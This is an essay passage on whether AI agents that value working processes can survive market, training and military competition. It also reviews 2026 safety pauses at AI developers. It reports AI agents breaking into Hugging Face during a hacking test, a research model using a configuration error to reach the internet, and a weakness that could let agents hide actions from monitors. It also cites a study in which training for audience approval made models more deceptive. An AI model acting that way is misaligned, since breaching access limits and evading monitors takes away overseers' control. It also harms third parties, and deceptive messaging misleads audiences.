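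In the worked example, each player chooses a quantity, and some players overestimate what their own efforts earn. For a numerical version, suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm's profit per unit is 100 minus its own output minus half its rival's output. An overconfident firm acts as though it earned 5 more per unit than it does.

| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
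|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is overconfident | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| The first firm is overconfident, and the second can see it | 1,607 | 1,547 |
| The first firm is overconfident, and the second cannot see it | 1,594 | 1,550 |
| Both firms are overconfident, and both can see it | 1,554 | 1,554 |

The first firm profits from making too much only if the second firm can see that it will and cuts its own output in response. Otherwise, the first firm has made a mistake. Overconfidence spreads when it is visible, because a firm that faces an overconfident rival earns 1,554 if it is overconfident too and 1,547 if it isn't. Both firms end up about 3 per cent poorer than they started, which is another example of Alexander's multipolar trap, with beliefs in place of sacrifices.

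The theorem is less encouraging for path-valuing agents than it sounds, because the bias that helps can be the opposite of the one they have. Heifetz and colleagues note that if a little altruism pays in some game, a little spite will hurt, and vice versa. In the example, a firm that acted as if each unit cost 5 more than it did would earn only 1,580, because its rival would produce more. An agent that enjoys slow work, and so gets less done, looks more like this reluctant firm than the overconfident one.

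The proof also requires actions that can vary smoothly, but the scheduling agent either copies the published method or works out its own. If it puts a small weight on working out its own method, it still copies, and its rivals have nothing to react to. If the weight is large enough to change its choice, it loses 10 units at once, and the argument about small steps no longer applies.

This argument depends on others being able to see the agent's preference. Heifetz and colleagues showed that in their example the bias survives even if each player gets only a noisy signal of the other's aims. Several other economists have found that when nobody can see anyone's preferences, pursuing the true payoff is stable. Millidge thinks AIs may be able to read one another's code and internal activity far better than people can read faces. That would make an AI's preferences more credible than a person's,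 but a client would also need proof that the owner had not retrained the agent since the inspection. And if clients could watch every test an agent ran, they wouldn't need to care whether it enjoyed testing. Millidge similarly argues that many human values exist to prevent cheating and might fade if nobody could cheat.

Companies have one commercial reason to build such an agent on purpose. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players can usually gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from their own. A company might negotiate through an agent that values fair procedure for its own sake and will walk away from a profitable deal if the other side breaks the rules. The owner profits because the other side behaves better, whereas in Becker's model an owner who did not share the agent's taste would only lose money by it.

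A commenter under Millidge's talk expects arrangements of this kind to be fragile. People often cooperate even when they would gain by not doing so, which makes them exploitable. The commenter thinks this cooperation works while only people are involved, but will collapse once there are flexible, selfish agents that can copy themselves quickly.

### Taking the hard route to show off

Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of a large tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health to peahens. An agent that solved problems by inefficient routes might likewise prove its ability to customers. Bostrom considers whether play, humour and art could survive among advanced minds because they are hard to fake. He can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubt.

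Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which digital minds may not need because they could reproduce by copying themselves. Advanced minds may also prove their qualities more easily through auditors, much as professional lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits and Rolex watches. Even displays that survive need not be worth keeping. Bostrom says that future displays might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

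Developers already use something like Bostrom's auditors when they publish their models' test scores. Displays also need to happen only occasionally. An agent that proved itself by solving one famous problem unaided could copy published methods for the rest of the year and use almost no extra resources overall. Display might therefore preserve an occasional feat, but it would give agents no reason to take inefficient routes in ordinary work.

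### Buyers who want the process

Some users want an agent that takes the slower route. Chess programs offer opponents that deliberately play below their full strength, because beginners want a game that doesn't end in a quick defeat. In 2025 the largest AI companies began to offer something similar to students. Anthropic announced a learning mode for Claude in April, at first for universities, which guides students with questions instead of giving them answers. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. Anthropic also gave its programming tool a setting in which Claude occasionally stops and leaves a piece of code for the user to write.

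In these products, as in the tutoring program described earlier, the learner's effort matters, not the agent's. An outcome-driven agent can therefore serve this market as well as a path-valuing one.

The modes are also cheap to keep. OpenAI built study mode by giving its existing model special instructions, so it could keep offering the mode even if few students used it. Many students seem to want something quicker. Anthropic's report *How University Students Use Claude* (2025) examined about 575,000 conversations from before learning mode was widely available. In about 47 per cent of them, the student wanted an answer or a finished piece of work with little back and forth. In ChatGPT, an impatient student can switch study mode off mid-conversation.

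Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how the slower route affects learning in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints but not the answer. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only their books, and students with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher.

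The students then took an exam without any AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students with books. Holding back the answer therefore prevented the harm but did not teach students more than a textbook did. Some of the tutoring version's lead in practice also came from correct solutions that the researchers had put in its instructions, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, so that lead would probably shrink.

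The students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. A student choosing between a quick helper and a slow one from experience would therefore notice nothing wrong with the quick one. A school that sets exams without AI can see the difference in learning, so it has a reason to pay for the slow helper, which would keep a niche open for such agents.

### Changing what succeeds

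If no customer wants the trait, someone else has to protect it. Bostrom considers preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from arising, but he thinks this could help only marginally, because such minds would keep emerging unless society banned experimentation and stopped developing. He prefers to change the conditions so that the minds we value are the ones that succeed. He denies that this would mean propping up the weak, because who counts as strong always depends partly on a society's laws and institutions.

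A ban on outsourcing would be the simplest policy, but in Bostrom's story it would stop minds from buying in skills even for the tasks where this was most productive. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize whole minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns. Nobody would have to drive out all the efficient minds, because many would be harmless or useful, and some could leave everyone else better off by adding to the total resources.

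In the earlier example of running costs, each outcome-driven agent had 20 left to reinvest and each path-valuing agent had 10. Suppose a government taxes the outcome-driven agents and subsidizes the path-valuing ones so that both kinds grow at the same rate. If path-valuing agents make up a tenth of the total, a tax of 1 on each outcome-driven agent pays for a subsidy of 9 to each path-valuing one, and each agent then has 19. If they make up half, the tax has to be 5, and each agent has 15. The tax rises in proportion to the path-valuing agents' share, so a small niche is cheap to protect.

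Bostrom gives three reasons why a tax might be needed to support such minds, even though one might expect people who value them to pay for them voluntarily. By comparison, governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy their money now. First, efficient minds might become powerful enough to rob the others, either openly or by getting unfair laws passed. Second, even without doing so, they could be the first to claim unowned resources. Third, the minds we value might change their tastes over time, and their numbers would fall unless as many minds changed in the other direction. As a precaution, he suggests that a mind about to alter itself could give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to undo the change.

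His remaining answer is that people would each expect others to pay. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay £10 to know that such minds will still exist in the distant future, and preserving the minds would cost £5 million. Everybody would gain if each paid £5. But no single £5 makes a noticeable difference, so nobody pays and the minds disappear.

This reasoning is stronger for Bostrom's minds than for AI agents that value process. He is concerned with conscious beings who love, joke and play, and people would probably want such beings to exist. It is less clear that a million people would each pay £10 to preserve scheduling software that values working out its own methods.

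### Why one country's protection might not last

A tax that protects a tenth of a country's agents leaves the country with 19 to reinvest for every 20 that a neighbour without such agents has. If the two countries start equal and grow at 19 and 20 per cent a year (continuous rates, as in the earlier growth-gap calculation), the protective country's share of their joint resources falls to a tenth in about 220 years. If it protected half its agents and grew at 15 per cent, this would take 44 years. If both countries grew ten times as fast, as digital minds might, it would take 22 years in the first case and about 4 in the second.

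Bostrom argues that if a protective policy lowers a country's total output, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", as competition between states. Rulers who saw this coming might give up the policy long before a rival forced them to. Japan's retreat from firearms depended on the absence of outside rivals. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could sustain protection, because it would have no outside competitors. *Singleton* is his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a permanent alliance, a very powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone upholds.

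He also describes how a singleton might arise from conflict. If war broke out over resources, the efficient minds might not all be on one side. Coalitions would compete for allies, and some hobbyists might join the winning coalition. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the winners could not turn on these hobbyists afterwards. The hobbyists would then be safe for good, but the war would have been destructive and others like them would probably have died in it.

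Bostrom's argument is about the very long run. A country that gave up one percentage point of growth to shelter a small niche could do so for generations before it fell far behind. Bostrom also makes an exception for policies that raise a country's total output. Such policies will not put the country at a disadvantage, even if they shelter agents that look inefficient.

### When protection makes the protector stronger

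*Studies On Slack* (2020), a later essay on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes when this exception might apply. Alexander uses *slack* to mean freedom from competition. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals where an eye needs three parts. Each part raises an animal's food needs by 1 per cent and is useless without the other two. If the least fit animals always die, those with a single part die out before the next part can evolve. If competition is weaker, perhaps because a disaster has emptied the land, some survive long enough for their descendants to evolve complete eyes and outcompete all the other animals. Alexander adds that eyes would not spread if there were no competition at all.

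Evolution needs less slack when the population is larger. Suppose each part of an eye arises in one birth in a million, and each part an animal carries reduces its offspring by 1 per cent. In a population of a billion, about 100,000 animals will have one part at any time, and about five will have two. A complete eye then appears about once every 200,000 generations, even with no slack. In a population of a million, it takes a thousand times as long. Developers who can try millions of variants of an AI agent may therefore need much less slack than animals do.

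Alexander also gives examples from business, though he says he isn't sure of the history. After the Second World War, Japan used high tariffs to protect its carmakers from better American rivals. Toyota used the time to develop a more efficient way to make cars, and low American tariffs then allowed the improved cars to win customers in the United States. Bell Labs invented the transistor and the laser while its parent company had a monopoly. Xerox, which had a monopoly on photocopiers, invented the modern personal computer but was not the first to bring one to market. By contrast, Sears, the American department store chain, made its departments compete with one another, which did much to ruin it, according to the account Alexander cites.

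In these cases the protected activity eventually produced a benefit, or could have. Alexander describes a strategy game in which a civilisation that is safe from attack can accept being 10 per cent weaker next turn to be 100 per cent stronger ten turns later. A far-sighted, outcome-driven player would accept that trade too. But an agent that reworks a published method because it enjoys doing so uses up slack without producing any later benefit.

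A commenter called phi suggests a better role for such agents, arguing that more slack produces better research only if the researchers want to do good research for its own sake. Selfish researchers with secure jobs will play video games, and selfish monopolists will buy yachts. This seems right about people, because a university cannot watch everything its professors do. It is less clearly true of AI agents, since an outcome-driven agent trying to make a discovery within ten years has no reason to play video games. The argument would still hold if developers could not specify what counts as a good discovery and could only build an agent that liked searching for one.

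Slate Star Codex also explains why slack usually has to come from above. An animal that chose to compete less would die, but a group can give its members slack if it binds them with rules and competes with other groups. For example, universities give tenure to good researchers, and if tenure leads to better work, those universities should become more famous and others should copy them.

Such rules can fail if they reward the wrong thing. The essay describes scientists who divided insects into groups, killed any group that grew too large and rewarded the groups that stayed small. They hoped the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but the insects began to eat one another's young instead. A subsidy for AI agents that take their time could fail in the same way, by attracting outcome-driven agents that copy the answer in a minute and then sit idle for a day.

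Millidge's objection that life free from competition mostly drifts also applies to Alexander's animals, and Alexander would probably agree. Slack lets animals with half an eye exist by chance, and selection later favours the few that turn out to be useful. But later selection would not favour a taste for inefficient routes if that taste never became useful. Slack stops competitors from eliminating the taste, but it gives developers no reason to preserve it. If each redesign carried a 5 per cent risk of losing the taste, fewer than one agent in ten would still have it after 50 redesigns, even without rivals. Anyone who wanted to keep it would have to test each new version and reject those that had lost it.

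### The control that protection requires

Permanent protection means deciding which agents may exist and how far they may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, at least against agents that want only growth, but he is frightened by what it would involve. It might include limits on reproduction, technical progress, military power and settling space. He compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

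He doubts that anyone could do it well. Those in charge would have to spot threats while they were still small and prevent conflict inside and outside their system. They would have to keep their values from drifting without freezing them, because he wants people to keep learning and changing their minds. People who call for control also tend to imagine the version they would like, but they might get a totalitarian or incompetent one. Bostrom shares part of this worry, warning that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He doesn't claim that anyone should try to build a singleton now.

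Carlsmith also mentions the vices of guilds and monopolies. Guilds are a close parallel because some protected a way of working by forbidding quicker methods. Customers paid higher prices as a result, and outsiders could not enter the trade. A law that favoured path-valuing AI agents would similarly deny better service to people who wanted it, unless the state paid for the difference out of taxes.

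The danger of protection depends on how ambitious it is. Ordinary outcome-driven agents are useful, and a country could shelter a few path-valuing ones alongside them with no more control than it needs to subsidise small farms. The dangerous powers would be necessary only to guarantee that shelter everywhere and forever.

### Who pays, and what ends it

| How the agent survives | Who pays | What ends it |
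|---|---|---|
| It uses a rare method in a crowded market | Nobody, once crowding costs rivals more than the agent's tastes cost it | Outcome-driven agents adopt other methods, or the crowding eases |
| Others trust or respect its preferences | Clients, who get more reliable work | Clients can check the work directly, or the agent learns to fake the preference |
| It shows off its ability | Customers, for an occasional display | A cheaper test of ability |
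| Buyers want the process | Customers, schools or parents | Tastes change, or an outcome-driven agent supplies the same experience |
| A government subsidises it | Taxpayers or rival agents | Voters lose interest, or faster-growing countries gain the upper hand |
| It has slack | An owner with savings or a monopoly | The money runs out, a rival appears, or the taste drifts away |
| A singleton protects it | Everyone under its rule | The singleton collapses or changes its aims |

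Some of these arrangements can last even if nobody wants to protect the agent. Clients will keep paying for an agent that tests thoroughly as long as they cannot check the tests themselves, whatever they think of its values. An agent whose taste is no use to anyone else has to rely on savings, subsidies or a singleton, and each of these lasts only while somebody with power chooses to continue it. For example, an owner with savings of 120 whose agent loses 10 a year can keep it going for 12 years, and then has to find more money, retrain the agent or switch it off.

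## What buyers and developers of AI agents have rewarded so far

Most arrangements that could sustain path-valuing agents depend on somebody being willing to pay, and a market experiment could test that directly. Researchers would offer customers path-valuing and outcome-driven agents of equal ability and see which kind gained market share. Two experiments with competing AI agents come close, but one tested how agents choose between offers and the other tested how training for popularity affects honesty. Prices, training methods and safety delays also provide some evidence of what buyers and developers will tolerate. All this evidence is indirect, because none of it involves an agent known to value a difficult route for its own sake.

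### A market in which the first answer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. One set of agents shops for customers and another represents businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music, and an order that misses any of these is worth nothing to her. Her agent searches, asks businesses what they offer, collects proposals and pays. Its score is the value of a satisfied request minus the price, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items.

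The agents ran on models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of them. When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three businesses that best matched the request, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible score.

The agents were much worse at comparing offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first proposal in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The researchers conclude that businesses in such a market could gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell.

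How worrying this is depends on whether the agents passed up better proposals. In a related test of whether the order of search results mattered, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one, and a busy person might do the same. A test in which the best proposal always came last would show how much quality the agents give up for speed.

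The bias disadvantages slow replies, but not slow work. The scheduling agent from the earlier example could send its proposal within a second and then spend a day working out its own method, because the score doesn't include delivery time. Neither side learned from past orders, so a restaurant could not win repeat customers by taking more trouble or lose them by disappointing people. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding this kind of learning next, which would matter a great deal to an agent whose work is slow but reliable.

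Thorough shopping did not help customers either. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and customers' total welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations clutter the agent's working memory and bring in more poor proposals early, which agents that favour first offers then accept. An agent that liked to explore would have gained nothing in this market unless it also judged what it found better.

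A business that sells careful work needs customers to believe that its work is careful. Some businesses in the experiment advertised invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely ignored these claims, while gpt-oss-20b and a small Qwen model paid those businesses more often. Frank's argument that visible preferences can be an advantage requires buyers who can tell real thoroughness from false advertising. The stronger models could at least resist the false advertising, but the experiment did not test whether they would recognise real thoroughness.

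### What training for sales, votes and attention did to honesty

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience and then checked whether they had become less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

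GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or misleading claims. The table shows the second version's results. The gain in win rate is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 per cent.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
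| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original description of a protective case for a Garmin smartwatch did not mention its material, but the trained model told customers it was silicone. The rates started low, however. Llama's training produced about three more misleading sales pitches in every thousand. The paper's summary reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which means about three more false posts in every hundred.

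The summary also makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look neater than it was. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales and 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different versions of the training. The version that sold most raised deception by 5.7 per cent. Success and deception often rose together, but not always. Qwen became more deceptive about products while selling hardly any more of them, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

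The gain in sales was measured with a simulated audience, but human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent).

Honesty and a taste for difficult routes both rule out some ways of making a sale. El and Zou's training did not reward honesty, so it strengthened any lie that pleased the audience. It would have weakened a taste for difficult routes in the same way if that taste had made the messages less appealing. However, each model competed only with its own alternative drafts. No firm lost customers, and no developer decided whether to release the dishonest version. The experiment shows what can happen to a trait that goes unrewarded in training, but it leaves out the human breeders on whom Boudry and Friederich rely.

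### Paying for a result and paying for a route

Buyers have become used to getting the same ability for much less money. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. In November 2022, the price was $20 per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By October 2024, it had fallen to 7 cents, halving about every three months on average.

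At that pace, a path-valuing agent with a process cost of 10 per cent would cost what its outcome-driven rival had cost about two weeks earlier. It would never catch up, because the rival's price keeps falling too. The difference may be trivial on small jobs, since few people would change supplier to save a tenth of 7 cents, but a firm that runs agents on long jobs all day will spend enough for a tenth to matter.

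Buyers pay for slow work when it gives them better answers. Since late 2024, developers have let them choose how long a model reasons. OpenAI gave its o1 model low, medium and high settings, and Anthropic let users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet limit the number of tokens it used for reasoning. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025, it charged $0.60 per million output tokens with reasoning switched off and $3.50 with it switched on. Reasoning therefore cost buyers nearly six times as much per token, and it usually required more tokens.

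These buyers want a correct proof or a program that runs, and they turn the setting down when a quick answer will do. To reward an agent that values the path itself, they would have to leave the setting high even when a quick answer was just as good. The learning modes described earlier are a partial exception, because their buyers want effort from the student, not the agent.

Developers have also trained models to drop reasoning that does not help. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described one method in its January 2025 report on its Kimi k1.5 model. The model answers the same problem several times, and each correct answer receives an extra reward of

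0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

If three correct answers take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their extra rewards are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but cannot gain any for being short, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up quickly. The Kimi team found that this penalty could slow learning early in training, so they introduced it later. Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus also depended on timing, and worked best when they removed it partway through training.

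This is closer to a direct test than either market experiment, because it compares routes that reach the same result and penalises the longer one. A model that habitually worked out a known method for itself would earn less reward each time it did so, until the habit weakened. The penalty depends on length rather than motive, though, so a taste for working things out could survive wherever it took no extra tokens.

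### What developers have given up for safety

Safety measures are a test of whether developers will keep something that slows them down while their rivals keep moving. Developers say they want these measures, and some of the resulting slowdown is public knowledge.

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Anthropic was describing its own position in Alexander's trap. It still said it wanted the safeguards but thought it could not stop for them alone, as expected if competition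 outweighs developers' preferences.

Events in the summer had the opposite effect. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Tighter security took a lot of engineering work and delayed research. Monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work used.

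By Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of 20 per cent on the monitored work. If output rises in proportion to computing power, this equals a loss of about 17 per cent of output, more than the scheduling agent's 10 per cent. A leading developer can evidently accept such a loss on part of its work and remain competitive. But OpenAI accepted it to prevent more break-ins, which matter to its customers, its lawyers and the government. An agent that copies a published method does not cause break-ins, so no comparable event would push a developer towards path-valuing agents.

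In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and it fixed the flaws they found.

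Outsiders could confirm only some of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

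### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries should agree on limits, and that their governments should then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting the evaluators. Slowing down depended on its rivals, and on an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could discuss it.

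Amodei's rivals supported the proposal, but governments did not. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave their support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

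Anthropic then went further than it had promised in September. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

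He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the 14-day rule would keep the newest model out of this research for 56 days, or about 15 per cent of the year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 240 to 360 days, and at the upper end researchers would nearly always be working with an older model. The longer wait would seriously handicap a company that adopted it alone, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

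### Whether the costs lasted, and who shared them

The pauses were short. OpenAI's two stoppages totalled about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year, and other research continued during at least the first. Anthropic's delay was still running in early December, with pretraining due to begin in January unless the company was dissatisfied with its progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A lasting transfer of staff could slow model development more than the six-week delay.

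*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original date. It adds that new products kept arriving, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its competitors.

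Anthropic postponed a model that no customer had seen, but it kept releasing other products and selling existing ones, so the sacrifice seems to have been confined to the new model. By Amodei's account, its largest earlier sacrifice was holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which he thought had used up much of a lead of several months. That also delayed a new product without affecting existing ones. Making agents take inefficient routes would be harder to bear, because it would make the products on sale slower or more expensive every day.

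Rivals shared the approval more than the delay. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and Anthropic postponed a run planned for November, so the two companies held back at different times. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. UA.News presents this as a proposal about future systems and reports no matching delay. The measure that spread most quickly was admitting outside evaluators, which slows developers little.

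The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. This ends when the laggard comes to think that losing control of AI would be more harmful, not when its supply of chips is restricted. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than any number of essays, since it gave every developer the same reason for alarm. The article also notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance, and a postponed training run is just as hard to detect.

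Amodei thinks good practices can spread through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but suspects some recruits name the practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If the effect is real, the tastes of scarce engineers can protect an inefficient trait, as customers' tastes can in Becker's analysis. Engineers could protect path-valuing agents if enough of them refused to build any other kind, but so far the practices they are said to ask for concern safety.

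### What would count as erosion

Falling monitoring costs do not by themselves show that competition is eroding safety. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring came to add 5 per cent to costs instead of 20. Protection would be as good as before if the monitors had become more efficient, but it would have eroded if OpenAI had stopped monitoring three-quarters of the work. Investigators should therefore track how much activity the monitors cover, how many workloads are exempt and how long each delay lasts, as well as the cost.

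The most informative comparison would be between a developer's delays when it is ahead and its delays when a rival is catching up. If delays shrink whenever the lead does, competition is limiting how cautious the developer can be, and Anthropic comes close to saying in its February policy that this would happen. The case against erosion would be stronger if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait after a rival overtook it, or lengthened the wait towards the 60 days that Amodei recommends.

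Anthropic's decision in January could be an early test, but only if somebody knows in advance what the company requires before it starts training. Otherwise, if training starts in January, it could be because the safeguards were ready or because the company had lost patience. The evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could find out which by recording the requirements and the planned date now, and later reporting whether Anthropic met the requirements or changed them.

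## What military competition has rewarded so far

People expect war to select more harshly than trade because an army that loses may get no second chance. A firm that loses a customer can compete for the next one, and if it goes bankrupt, its staff find other jobs. Courts can also enforce contracts between firms, but they can't make a hostile state keep a promise to hold back. A pause like the ones AI developers took in 2026 would therefore look far more dangerous to a general than to a developer.

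Speed can also decide a fight, though it rarely decides a sale. Suppose two drones spot each other at the same moment, and each shot has an even chance of destroying its target. One drone fires every 2 seconds and the other every 2.2 seconds. The faster drone wins about two duels in three, whereas a delivery drone that was slower by the same proportion would make only 9 per cent fewer deliveries. If the slower drone in the duel also had to wait 9 seconds for a person to approve its first shot, it would have a 3 per cent chance of surviving long enough to fire.

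However, war tests armies only occasionally, so an army can keep an inefficient habit through decades of peace. Even a defeat may not destroy its state. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest had almost stopped eliminating states after 1945.

Kenneth Waltz, a scholar of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike. Any state may use force, so each copies the weapons and methods of the most capable. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied its general staff. Britain and the United States did not, Waltz argued, because they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

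Prussian staff officers spent years of peace on maps, war games and railway timetables so that the army could move quickly when war came. Other states copied this laborious preparation because it won wars.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped revise American policy on autonomous weapons, examined their effects in *When Speed Kills* (2019), concentrating on their potential to act faster and to reduce human control. A country that fears losing within minutes has a reason to hand decisions to machines in advance, or to strike first in a crisis. If its rival reasons the same way, deterrence becomes less stable, and leaders have less time to notice a mistake and stop. Secrecy makes this worse because nobody can count a rival's software as they could count its tanks. But commanders also dislike weapons they cannot predict, which gives them a reason to go slowly.

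No armed force seems to have fielded an agent that values a way of working for its own sake. The nearest case is the human decision before a weapon fires, which takes time that a machine would not need. Armies keep this step because it serves other goals, such as obeying the law and not killing the wrong people. The practice shows how much delay they will accept for those goals, but not whether they would accept it from an agent that simply liked being slow.

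### The American rule on human judgement

The United States set its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further help from an operator once activated. The Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, says designers must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and the weapon must have worked reliably in realistic tests.

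Readers disagree about how much human involvement the directive requires. An article in War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and takes the required human judgement to be the decision to authorise force, made before the weapon is deployed. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the same words to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system. This second reading requires someone to watch the attack over a working communications link, whereas the first takes time only before launch.

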